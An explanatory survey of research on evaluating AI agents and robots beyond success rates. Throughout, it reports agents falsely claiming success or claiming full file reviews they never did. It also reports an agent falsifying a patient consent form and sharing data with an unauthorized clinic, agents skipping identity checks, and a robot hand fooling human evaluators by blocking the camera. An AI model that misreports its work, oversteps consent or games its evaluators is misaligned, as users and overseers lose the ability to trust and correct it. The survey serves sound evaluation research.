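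The run passed only because of this accident. Under the task's written criteria, the agent should not cancel or change the old reservation, and a new booking would have been acceptable. But the grading software also required an unchanged database, so it would have failed the agent for booking. Cao and colleagues found the same problem in a task about a grieving widower, whose $771 booking also never went through. They found few such cases in the runs they read, but Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in half of τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent that breaks a rule in a badly specified task may be doing what the customer reasonably wanted.

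### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of checkable rules. Further model calls then compare the agent's log with the list. The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect score, the agent had broken at least one procedure.

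Most of the violations were trivial. The instructions told the agent not to write to the customer and use a tool in the same message. Claude did both in one message 449 times, which was 62% of the 723 violations. The 48 would presumably be much smaller if that rule didn't count. In another 11 cases, Claude did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. In the published example, it correctly added $248 and $259.

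*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul et al., 2026) describes a similar case from a small study of research agents. The task was to add up the points that older drivers had scored in a Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 got the right total but skipped the mandatory calculation tool, and received 84 out of 100 for following the procedure. GPT-4.1-mini received 97 but got the total wrong. One task proves little, but it illustrates why a good procedure score can't replace checking the result.

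AgentPex did find one violation that a company would want to know about. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. The other two models never did this. Yet o4-mini had the best average score for following the required workflow, at 80.6 out of 100 compared with 59.2 for Claude, because it was much better at keeping its messages and tool calls apart.

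The validation also covered only a tiny sample of the flagged violations. People examined 13 and confirmed all of them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that AgentPex can penalize one mistake twice when the same instruction appears in two lists of rules.

### Rules taken from regulations

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks based on US regulations, covering banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one task, a customer disputes a bank transfer. Under Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments, a bank that requires written confirmation of a spoken complaint must tell the customer so and provide the address. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gives this notice, and a customer who isn't told may not send the confirmation.

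CXBench grades the outcome and the process separately. Fixed rules check things like the order of steps and whether the submitted form matches what the customer confirmed. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, assesses what the agent says, such as whether it promised a result it couldn't guarantee. To pass on process, a run must pass both the rule checks and the AI judge's assessment.

Across seven models, 582 of 840 runs (69.3%) passed on outcome, but only 116 (13.8% of all runs) also passed on process. The other 466 runs that passed on outcome (80.1%) were corrupt successes, meaning they failed on process. In banking, 94.3% of runs passed on outcome, but 5.7% passed on both.

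The judge alone rejected 329 of those 466 runs. The fixed rules rejected the other 137, or 24% of the runs that passed on outcome. This lower figure doesn't depend on an AI judge, but it does depend on which rules the designers chose. For example, insurance agents had to read a policy summary before checking whether the caller was entitled to report a claim. Forty-seven of the corrupt successes broke this rule, which comes from a company workflow rather than the regulations.

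A further experiment shows how much the choice of rules can matter. CXBench's software normally submits a form once the customer has confirmed it. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 submit forms itself, the share of its runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but CXBench was still penalizing agents for submitting forms directly. After the researchers removed the checks on submission, the share was 18.3%, so most of the drop came from the scoring.

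The judge seems fairly accurate at applying the rules. An expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failing verdicts. The judge also passed ten runs that the expert failed, so it was lenient more often than harsh. But the researchers had used those runs to refine the judge, and the expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer. Even a minor finding fails a run, so an accurate judge can still produce an alarming number of failures. Yu and colleagues note that a failure on CXBench doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

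### A test without an AI judge

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) grades agents with software rather than AI judges. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient get care, such as a new walker. The software checks each action as the agent takes it. The agent must have the necessary permission and a confirmed source for the facts it uses, and must not do anything the case prohibits.

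Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, agents achieved everything the case required in 921 runs, but broke a rule in 254 of those (28%). Violations were more common on harder cases, rising from 11% of successful runs on light cases to 45% on hard ones. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but in only 52.5% did it do so without a violation. Grok 4.6 achieved the outcomes less often, in 66.0% of its runs, but also did so without a violation in 52.5%.

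The 28% is close to the 24% from CXBench's fixed rules. The two benchmarks have different rules and tasks, so the match may be a coincidence, but the results do show that corrupt success isn't just a product of overly strict AI judges. BABA-Bench still relies partly on AI judgment, because a language model translates the agent's plain-language requests into operations that the software can check. The researchers didn't measure how accurate the translations were in these runs.

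Most of the permission problems concerned the patient's consent. In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter and allowed the agent to contact a primary care office. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, ticked a box on the consent form confirming that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it, without ever asking the patient. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic that the patient hadn't authorized and gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number. All 16 runs that achieved the required outcomes in this case falsified the same form.

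The agents don't seem to have broken rules to save effort. Successful runs with a violation took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for clean ones. Many agents had also read the relevant guidance. Among runs where the agent opened the guide to consent, 29% still had a permission violation, compared with 39% where it didn't. Giving two models a verified route through each case helped far more, raising their clean success rates from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. This suggests that agents can usually follow the rules when given the necessary steps, but overlook some of those steps when they have to plan for themselves.

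### Wasted steps in computer use

Checking the steps can also reveal wasted effort, which is a different problem from breaking rules. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 305 tasks on Linux desktops, divided into 2,814 subgoals that build on each other. People spent more than 5,000 hours labeling which steps in recorded runs advanced or completed each subgoal. The researchers then tested AI judges against these 67,264 labels. The best judge agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, nearly as often as a second person did (95.6%). It was much less reliable on whether a particular step had made progress.

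In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all the feasible subgoals in about the same share of tasks (76.4% and 74.8%), but Sonnet took about twice as many steps (109 against 53). A task cost $2.47 with Sonnet and $9.56 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a customer who cared mainly about price might still choose Sonnet.

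These step-by-step measures are most useful to developers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) compared three small web agents with success rates between 34% and 37%. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl but was worse at completing the task once it had found it, so the two would need different training to improve. Neither study tested whether agents obtained consent or gave required notices, so their results can't show how common corrupt success is in computer use.

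### Which violations matter

A violation matters most when it changes what somebody pays, agrees to, believes or has to do. Some mandatory steps, such as identity checks, matter even when skipping them causes no harm that time. The table applies this test to examples from the studies. The last column is a judgment about who would care, not a legal finding.

| Violation | Study | Who would care |
|---|---|---|
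| Giving a patient's details to an unauthorized clinic | BABA-Bench | The patient and a privacy regulator |
| Changing an account without an identity check | AgentPex | The customer and a regulator |
| Omitting a notice required by law | CXBench | A regulator, and a customer who misses a deadline or step |
| Charging $209 after agreeing on $69 | Cao and colleagues | The customer, and probably a regulator |
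| Giving the wrong departure time | Cao and colleagues | The customer |
| Describing a regular customer as a Gold member | Cao and colleagues | The airline |
| Reading a policy summary too late | CXBench | At most, the company |
| Adding two prices correctly without the calculator | AgentPex | Probably nobody |
| Writing a message and using a tool at the same time | AgentPex | Probably nobody |

None of these studies reports what share of corrupt successes would remain if only the serious violations counted. BABA-Bench probably comes closest, because expert advocates reviewed the prohibited actions and most of its permission violations concern consent. But its 28% figure covers only one kind of work, and its cases were not a representative sample of that work.

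Gritta and colleagues propose giving more weight to steps that are riskier to skip, and Cao and colleagues suggest replacing their all-or-nothing rule with something similar. Someone would still have to decide which rules are serious, preferably before seeing how the agents perform. Sharma and colleagues would put that decision in the agent's instructions, which often present a security requirement and a style preference as equally binding.

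## Can evaluators rely on an agent's report that the work is done?

Evaluators can't rely on an agent's report alone. In a large set of customer-service tests, more than a third of the agents that failed still told the customer the job was done. AI judges often missed these false claims, although a newer model did well when researchers had it check each claim against the log. In long file reviews, agents that had skipped files usually claimed or implied they had read everything.

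### Failures that end with good news

The largest count, in Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), covers 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, by eight model families including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. τ²-bench checks the end state, which showed that 1,730 of the runs had failed. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an honest failure. A failed run was a false success if its message contained only success phrases, and ambiguous if it contained both kinds or neither.

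| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is closer to what a company would experience. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of success claims would be false. An agent's claim is therefore some evidence of success on tasks that agents usually get right, but the same tendency to claim success after failing does much more damage on tasks they often fail.

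False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% of the two Claude models', and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model reasons at length before it replies, but Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But search patterns can't distinguish an agent that reports a cancellation it never made from one that truthfully reports a cancellation it should not have made, because both runs fail and both messages sound successful.

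The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer can also operate and check the phone, so the customer's next message may expose a false claim that the problem is fixed. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. Letting users check the work would be an easy safeguard if it worked elsewhere, but the evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also differ from the others in many ways, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

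To check that the finding didn't depend on search patterns, Advani used AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated apps for things like email, payments and music. These agents finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, 1,425 (75.8%) were recorded as "success". The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani also left out runs that stopped without a verdict, and two of the four agent designs because they never recorded a failure.

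Based on the published counts, the two remaining designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false.

### Why AI judges missed the false claims

Advani asked five AI judges whether the agent had completed the task in each of 295 τ²-bench runs, and how confident they were. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

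The best score was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58. GPT-4o and o3-mini were close to guessing under most prompts. Giving the judges the official task description, including the expected actions, didn't help much. Sonnet scored 0.63 with the description, so a lack of information can't be the whole problem.

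Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Three of them rated runs with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a 0-to-1 completion scale than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. Part of that gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, but the judges were wrong to treat a confident closing as equally good evidence of success.

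AppWorld agents don't write closing messages, so the judges saw only a list of the agent's requests to the apps. Advani concludes that long, complicated lists misled the judges here by looking like finished work, even when the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing. GPT-4o got the best score, 0.54, when the prompt pointed out that looking things up can't complete a task that requires a change. With the same hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.37 to 0.27.

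The AppWorld scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because every run in that test had failed. The test compared runs in which the agent claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure. A perfect judge would have called them all failures and scored about 0.5, because it would have had no reason to rank one group above the other. The τ²-bench test included real successes, so it is better evidence that judges miss false claims, although its judges are now old models.

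### Simple classifiers and an unfair comparison

Advani also trained simple text classifiers that learn which words and word pairs are more common in false successes than in real ones. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on τ²-bench tasks that were not in the training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

The headline comparison is more dramatic. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best AI judge caught 13%. But the two methods can't have faced the same mix of runs. The share of false successes in a test set follows from three published numbers:

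$$\text{share of false successes} = \frac{\text{share of runs flagged} \times \text{share of flags that are correct}}{\text{share of false successes caught}}$$

Half of the classifier's flags were correct, which implies that $0.10 \times 0.50 / 0.72$, or 7%, of the runs it checked were false successes. For the judge, 58% of flags were correct, which implies $0.10 \times 0.58 / 0.13$, or 45%. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, so the judge's 13% is much better than it looks. The claim that classifiers catch four to eight times as many false successes is therefore unreliable. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes in this way, and the classifiers still did clearly better on it.

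These classifiers would also need retraining for each kind of work. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. The best classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but it too was sorting failed runs by whether the agent had claimed success, which anyone could read directly from the database.

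A classifier of this kind learns how agents tend to write when they are wrong, but it cannot check whether a refund exists. Advani recommends using one only to choose which runs a person should review, and checking claims directly against the records when mistakes would have serious consequences.

### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Checking the end state is harder when the task is to read something. A security review produces a report, and a report that lists no problems looks the same whether the agent read all the code or very little of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They say an agent is "overclaiming" when its final response reports work that its own log shows it didn't do, even if its conclusions are correct.

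Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. Agents audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents. The researchers asked agents to state how they scoped the review. They planted between one and four defects in each set of files and kept each set small enough for every leading commercial model to process at once. They ran 12 models 20 times per task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks.

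A file counted as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. The table gives the results by model.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Of these: claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
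|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
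| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

In total, agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs. They opened every file in only 366 runs, so even if they claimed a full review in all 366, more than half of their claims were false.

In the most extreme published case, Claude Sonnet 5 had to vet 240 proofs, three of which were faulty. It opened one proof, reported that it had read all 240 in full, and found none of the faulty ones. In a less extreme case, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 files in a payments service, "not a sample", when it had left 46 unopened. It found three of the four defects, and the fourth was in a file it hadn't opened. A user would have had little reason to doubt that report, since most of its findings were real.

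Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where defects were hard to spot. But users could at least tell from those agents' reports where to look next.

Some features of the design probably raised the overclaiming rates. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered the evidence because simpler sets didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. The tasks were also developed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. In other ways the test was lenient. Among runs that opened every file, 18% read less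 than half of the lines, and none of those counted as overclaiming. The AI judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete runs, but it could still have been wrong.

Another experiment tested whether splitting up the work would help. Six models did the same tasks 600 times with instructions to delegate to subagents (extra agents that each handle part of a job) and 600 times without any. Delegation raised the average share of files opened from 87% to 97%, and the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that falsely claimed a full review or hid the gap rose from 81% to 94%.

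Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty. Someone who receives the reports would still be better off with subagents, because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, which reduced misleading reports from about 276 to 183.

### Reports from real coding work

Benchmarks can't show how often people at work get unreliable reports from agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) uses SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It defines a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it.

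To find clear examples, the study started with 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. It kept cases in which the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims that could be classified, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the work. The others misreported details such as counts or test results, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

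The overstated claims were rarely invented from nothing. In 110 of them, the agent announced that the work was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, the code didn't handle a situation that the agent had promised it would. In another 56, the agent treated a real but limited step, such as a test with a simulated service, as proof that the whole thing worked. (Two claims fit more than one of these descriptions.)

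In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The tests were sound, but an evaluator who relied on them would have approved the work even though the pull request had not been updated.

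The 69.3% is a share of challenged claims, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstate success. It may also exaggerate how much of the problem is overstated success, since developers are more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong number in a summary.

To better gauge how common the problem is, the researchers examined 435 reports from a separate random sample of conversations and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.2%). That figure includes minor errors and claims that were unsupported but possibly true, so it doesn't mean that 37% of the reports presented unfinished work as finished. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, and the study gives no rates by model.

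After a challenge, correcting an unfaithful claim took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. Some corrections took far longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These figures cover only the unfaithful claims that somebody noticed.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge could find the false claims before a user did. They instructed GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in a report and compare it with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave it the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one report, the agent had promised a list with "infinite scroll", but only the judge with detailed instructions noticed that the code loaded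 more items only when the user pressed a button.

These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, but the model was newer and the question was different. Deciding whether one specific claim matches the log is probably easier than deciding whether a whole task succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels may share some of the detector's errors, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

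### What developers report about their own models

AI companies now test for this behavior themselves and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that, according to the card for Claude Opus 5, the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work.

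The companies' results can look much better than those from outside tests. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that summarized the Claude Fable 5 card, reports that the model had a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% on code, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures could be accurate, because summarizing code is a different task from reading hundreds of files, but a low rate on one task doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other.

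Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception, but it also describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often complies when the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt) tell it to assert things it knows are false.

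## What does a success rate hide about robots and other embodied agents?

A success rate hides collisions, drops, repeated attempts and luck, and it can include tasks that a robot only appeared to complete. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known example from work with DeepMind, in which simulated robots were trained on human judgments of short videos. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging the videos into thinking it was grasping the object.

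### Why the fake grasp worked

In a camera image, a nearby hand can cover a distant object. In a simple model of a camera, a point at horizontal position $x$, height $y$ and distance $z$ appears in the image at $(x/z,\ y/z)$. A hand at $(1, 1, 5)$ and a ball at $(2, 2, 10)$ both appear at $(0.2, 0.2)$, although the ball is twice as far away. An evaluator who sees only the image will give the same score whether the hand has reached the ball or is only in front of it. Lang and colleagues analyzed this problem with partial views.

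*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method. A person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one, usually within five seconds. A reward model trained on these choices then scores the agent. The method assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. This accounts for careless clicks, but a bad camera angle misleads everyone in the same direction, so asking more people would not have helped.

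OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. It did not report how often the hand fooled people before or after the change.

A different failure occurred in the video game Pong when researchers collected human feedback only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that the reward model had to estimate the value of situations nobody had rated, and its estimates could be too high. Continued feedback can fix this, because people can see that endless rallies achieve nothing. It would not have fixed the grasping problem, because the people giving feedback there were wrong.

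### What counts as success

Most benchmarks for robot arms still score each attempt as a success or failure based on the final scene. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, used this rule to test four policies (here, trained programs that turn camera images into movements) on a cheap real arm. An attempt succeeded if the objects ended up in the right place without human help, so in the task of putting a pen in a holder, a robot that dropped the pen twice before inserting it would score the same as one that inserted it smoothly. Yu and Qiu therefore also measured how often the robots recovered from mistakes.

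In early experiments, success didn't always show the skill a task was meant to test. A robot can complete a task about colors or positions by relying on visual patterns that happen to work in that setting. For example, if the pink block is the target and is usually on the left, a robot that always reaches left will usually pick the correct block.

Small samples are another source of luck in success rates. Yu and Qiu ran each policy 20 times per task, which is a lot of work on a physical robot. But if a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

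Even success or failure is harder to establish for a robot than for software. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* that a computer command returns a code showing whether it failed. A robot that closes its gripper gets no such signal and may be holding the cup or nothing, so a person, a sensor or another model has to judge what happened.

### Differences between successful runs

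Simulators make it easy to measure how a robot moved, because they track the position of every object and record every contact. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) used this data to compare five types of policy on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots, such as lifting a tray and packing a box. It counted collisions and slips, and measured path length, coordination between the arms, and jerk, which is how abruptly a movement speeds up or slows down.

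The policy with the highest success rate on a task came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. In the box-packing task, π0.5 and ACT had similar success rates (54% and 48%), but ACT's movements had a quarter of the jerk and its paths were 2.7 times shorter.

ACT had the lowest jerk on all eight tasks but the highest success rate on only one. A robot that stood still would have no jerk and no collisions, so these measures are useful only alongside the success rate.

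Successful runs by real robots also vary in quality. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan et al., 2026) collected 2,301 recordings of 15 types of robot from 23 sources and labeled each one for completion, progress, harm, retries, and whether the robot could still have finished after a failure. Harm means unintended consequences such as collisions, spills or damage. The robots completed the task in 58% of the recordings, but 38.9% of those successes included harm, a retry or both. In 61.2% of the failures, the robot had completed part of the task, and in 90.7% it could still have finished without help.

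The 38.9% isn't an estimate for robots in general, because several of the sources were collected specifically to study failures and anomalies. GPT-6.1 Sol, an AI model, drafted the labels, and people reviewed about half of them. The model requested close-ups in 30.1% of recordings and extra frames in 59.8%. In a check of 400 labels that had raised no warning, reviewers agreed with 90%.

Navasardyan and colleagues combine the labels into a score from 0 to 5. A completed task starts at 5 points, and an incomplete one at 4 times the share of milestones reached. They subtract 0.5 for minor harm or 2 for severe harm, 0.5 for one or two retries or 1 for more, and 1 if a failed attempt can't be rescued. Three attempts at the same task might score as follows:

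| Attempt | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes after one drop with minor harm and one retry | 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 4 |
| Finishes after severe damage and three retries | 5 − 2 − 1 | 2 |
| Stops safely after three of four milestones | 4 × 0.75 | 3 |

The robot that stopped safely scores higher than the one that finished after causing severe damage. That ranking seems right for handling glassware, but some customers might prefer a finished job, and the researchers say the scoring weights may need to change with the application.

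People only partly share these priorities. When two annotators compared 200 pairs of recordings, the score matched their choices 80% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time. But when evaluators in an earlier project had rated two successful attempts as equally good, the new score tied them only 35% of the time. In most of the other pairs, it had penalized a retry or minor harm in one of the attempts. The evaluators may have thought these events unimportant, or may have missed them, as the two annotators sometimes did.

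In a further experiment, harmful events were common despite a very high success rate. The researchers trained a policy in simulation to put objects in a basket. With the most training data, it succeeded in 98% to 99% of test attempts, depending on how they had chosen the data, but 30% to 33% of attempts still included a harmful event. The definition of harm was broad and included bumping the table as well as dropping or knocking over an object, so many of these events may have been trivial. With the least data, training on the highest-scoring examples instead of any successful ones reduced the share of attempts with a harmful event from 40.1% to 31.9% and raised the success rate from 91.4% to 95.9%.

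### How consistently can people grade a robot's movements?

Experts can grade movement quite consistently when they use the same criteria. *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 13,000 recordings of real robot arms, some controlled by people and some by trained policies. For a smaller set, ten experts rated each attempt from 1 to 10 on completion, smoothness, visible collisions and speed. The rank correlation between one expert's scores and those of the others averaged 0.91, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. An automatic grader that used both video and records of the robot's movements reached 0.81, and it classified attempts as successes or failures with 90.6% accuracy.

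These correlations may overstate how well either the experts or the grader can distinguish one success from another. The experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, and success was one of their criteria, so some of the agreement must come from ranking successes above failures.

A score can agree much less with human rankings when only successful attempts are compared. In a small test by Navasardyan and colleagues, one person ranked 10 to 15 attempts at each of three tasks. The researchers' score correlated at 0.86 with the person's ranking of all attempts, but at only 0.50 among successes. Simply counting retries did better among successes, at 0.78, while two video-based reward models reached only 0.22.

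### Dangerous steps that cause no harm

A household robot can also take a risk that leaves no trace. Suppose a robot has to heat soup and wipe the counter. It leaves a cloth beside the lit burner for a minute, then puts it away and turns off the stove. The soup is hot, the counter is clean and nothing burned, so an evaluator who looks only at the final scene would approve.

Most of the measures above would miss this too. The robot may have moved smoothly without hitting anything. RoboGrade's harm label records only actual consequences, so the 38.9% doesn't count near misses like this one. Navasardyan and colleagues also note that their score doesn't assess whether an instruction was safe to carry out.

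An evaluator could catch the cloth hazard by checking a rule throughout the task, such as keeping cloth away from a lit burner. CXBench applies similar fixed rules to customer service. But someone has to think of the hazard in advance, and the evaluator has to know where the cloth was at every moment, which is much easier in a simulated kitchen than in a real one.

### How accurate are video judges?

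Developers increasingly use AI models to judge robots' attempts from video. Navasardyan and colleagues tested eleven such models on their recordings. The table shows some of the results as balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each type of case. Guessing would score 50% on completion and about 33% on harm and retries, which each have three levels.

| Judge | Task completed | Severity of harm | Number of retries |
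|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 84.2% | 51.9% | 52.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 59.5% | 38.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.1% | 34.2% | 31.0% |

These figures imply that Claude Opus 5.5's rates of false approval and false rejection add up to 20.6%, so it approved at most 20.6% of the failed attempts, or about 10% if the two rates were equal. Gemma 4 12B did barely better than guessing.

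Even the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, often missed serious problems. It correctly classified more than 93% of the recordings without harm or retries, but only 34.1% of those with severe harm or at least three retries. The test was strict, because a judge got no credit for noticing an event, such as a drop, unless it also gave the correct time, usually to within three seconds.

A judge that is right 90% of the time can still be very useful if the robot can try again. Wang, Wang and colleagues work out how useful. Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, that the judge is right with probability $\alpha$, and that the robot retries whenever the judge reports a failure, up to $k$ attempts in all. The chance of a "failed" verdict is $r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$, and the chance that the step ends in a real success is

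$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}$$

With $p = 0.85$ and $k = 5$, a task of ten steps would turn out as follows:

| Judge | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt per step | 20% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64% |
| Right 90% of the time | 82% |
| Always right | 99.9% |

With the 90% judge, nearly all of the remaining failures are false approvals, in which the robot moves on from a step it hasn't completed. Allowing more retries would hardly help, because a false approval doesn't trigger one. The formula also assumes that repeating a finished step does no harm, but pouring a drink twice can make the glass overflow.

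### Training robots on a video judge's verdicts

Mistakes in judging a robot's success matter more when the judgments also serve as the training reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. The models scored each attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers' own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. Accuracy varied a lot with the robot, scene and viewpoint. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 points on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another.

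An average error doesn't measure how often a judge approves failures, since a judge that scores too low and one that scores too high can have the same average error. The scoring guide also covers only the final state, so a robot that knocks over a glass on the way can still score 5. A judge can therefore watch the whole video and still evaluate only the output.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with rewards from three sources. The table shows its success rate over 20 attempts.

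| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few attempts, the gap between the person and RoboReward 8B could be due to chance, but the gap between the two models is harder to attribute to chance. The poor results with Gemini's rewards don't show that the robot learned to exploit its evaluator, because random errors in the rewards also slow learning. The hand in front of the camera and the endless Pong rally are much clearer examples of an agent doing so.

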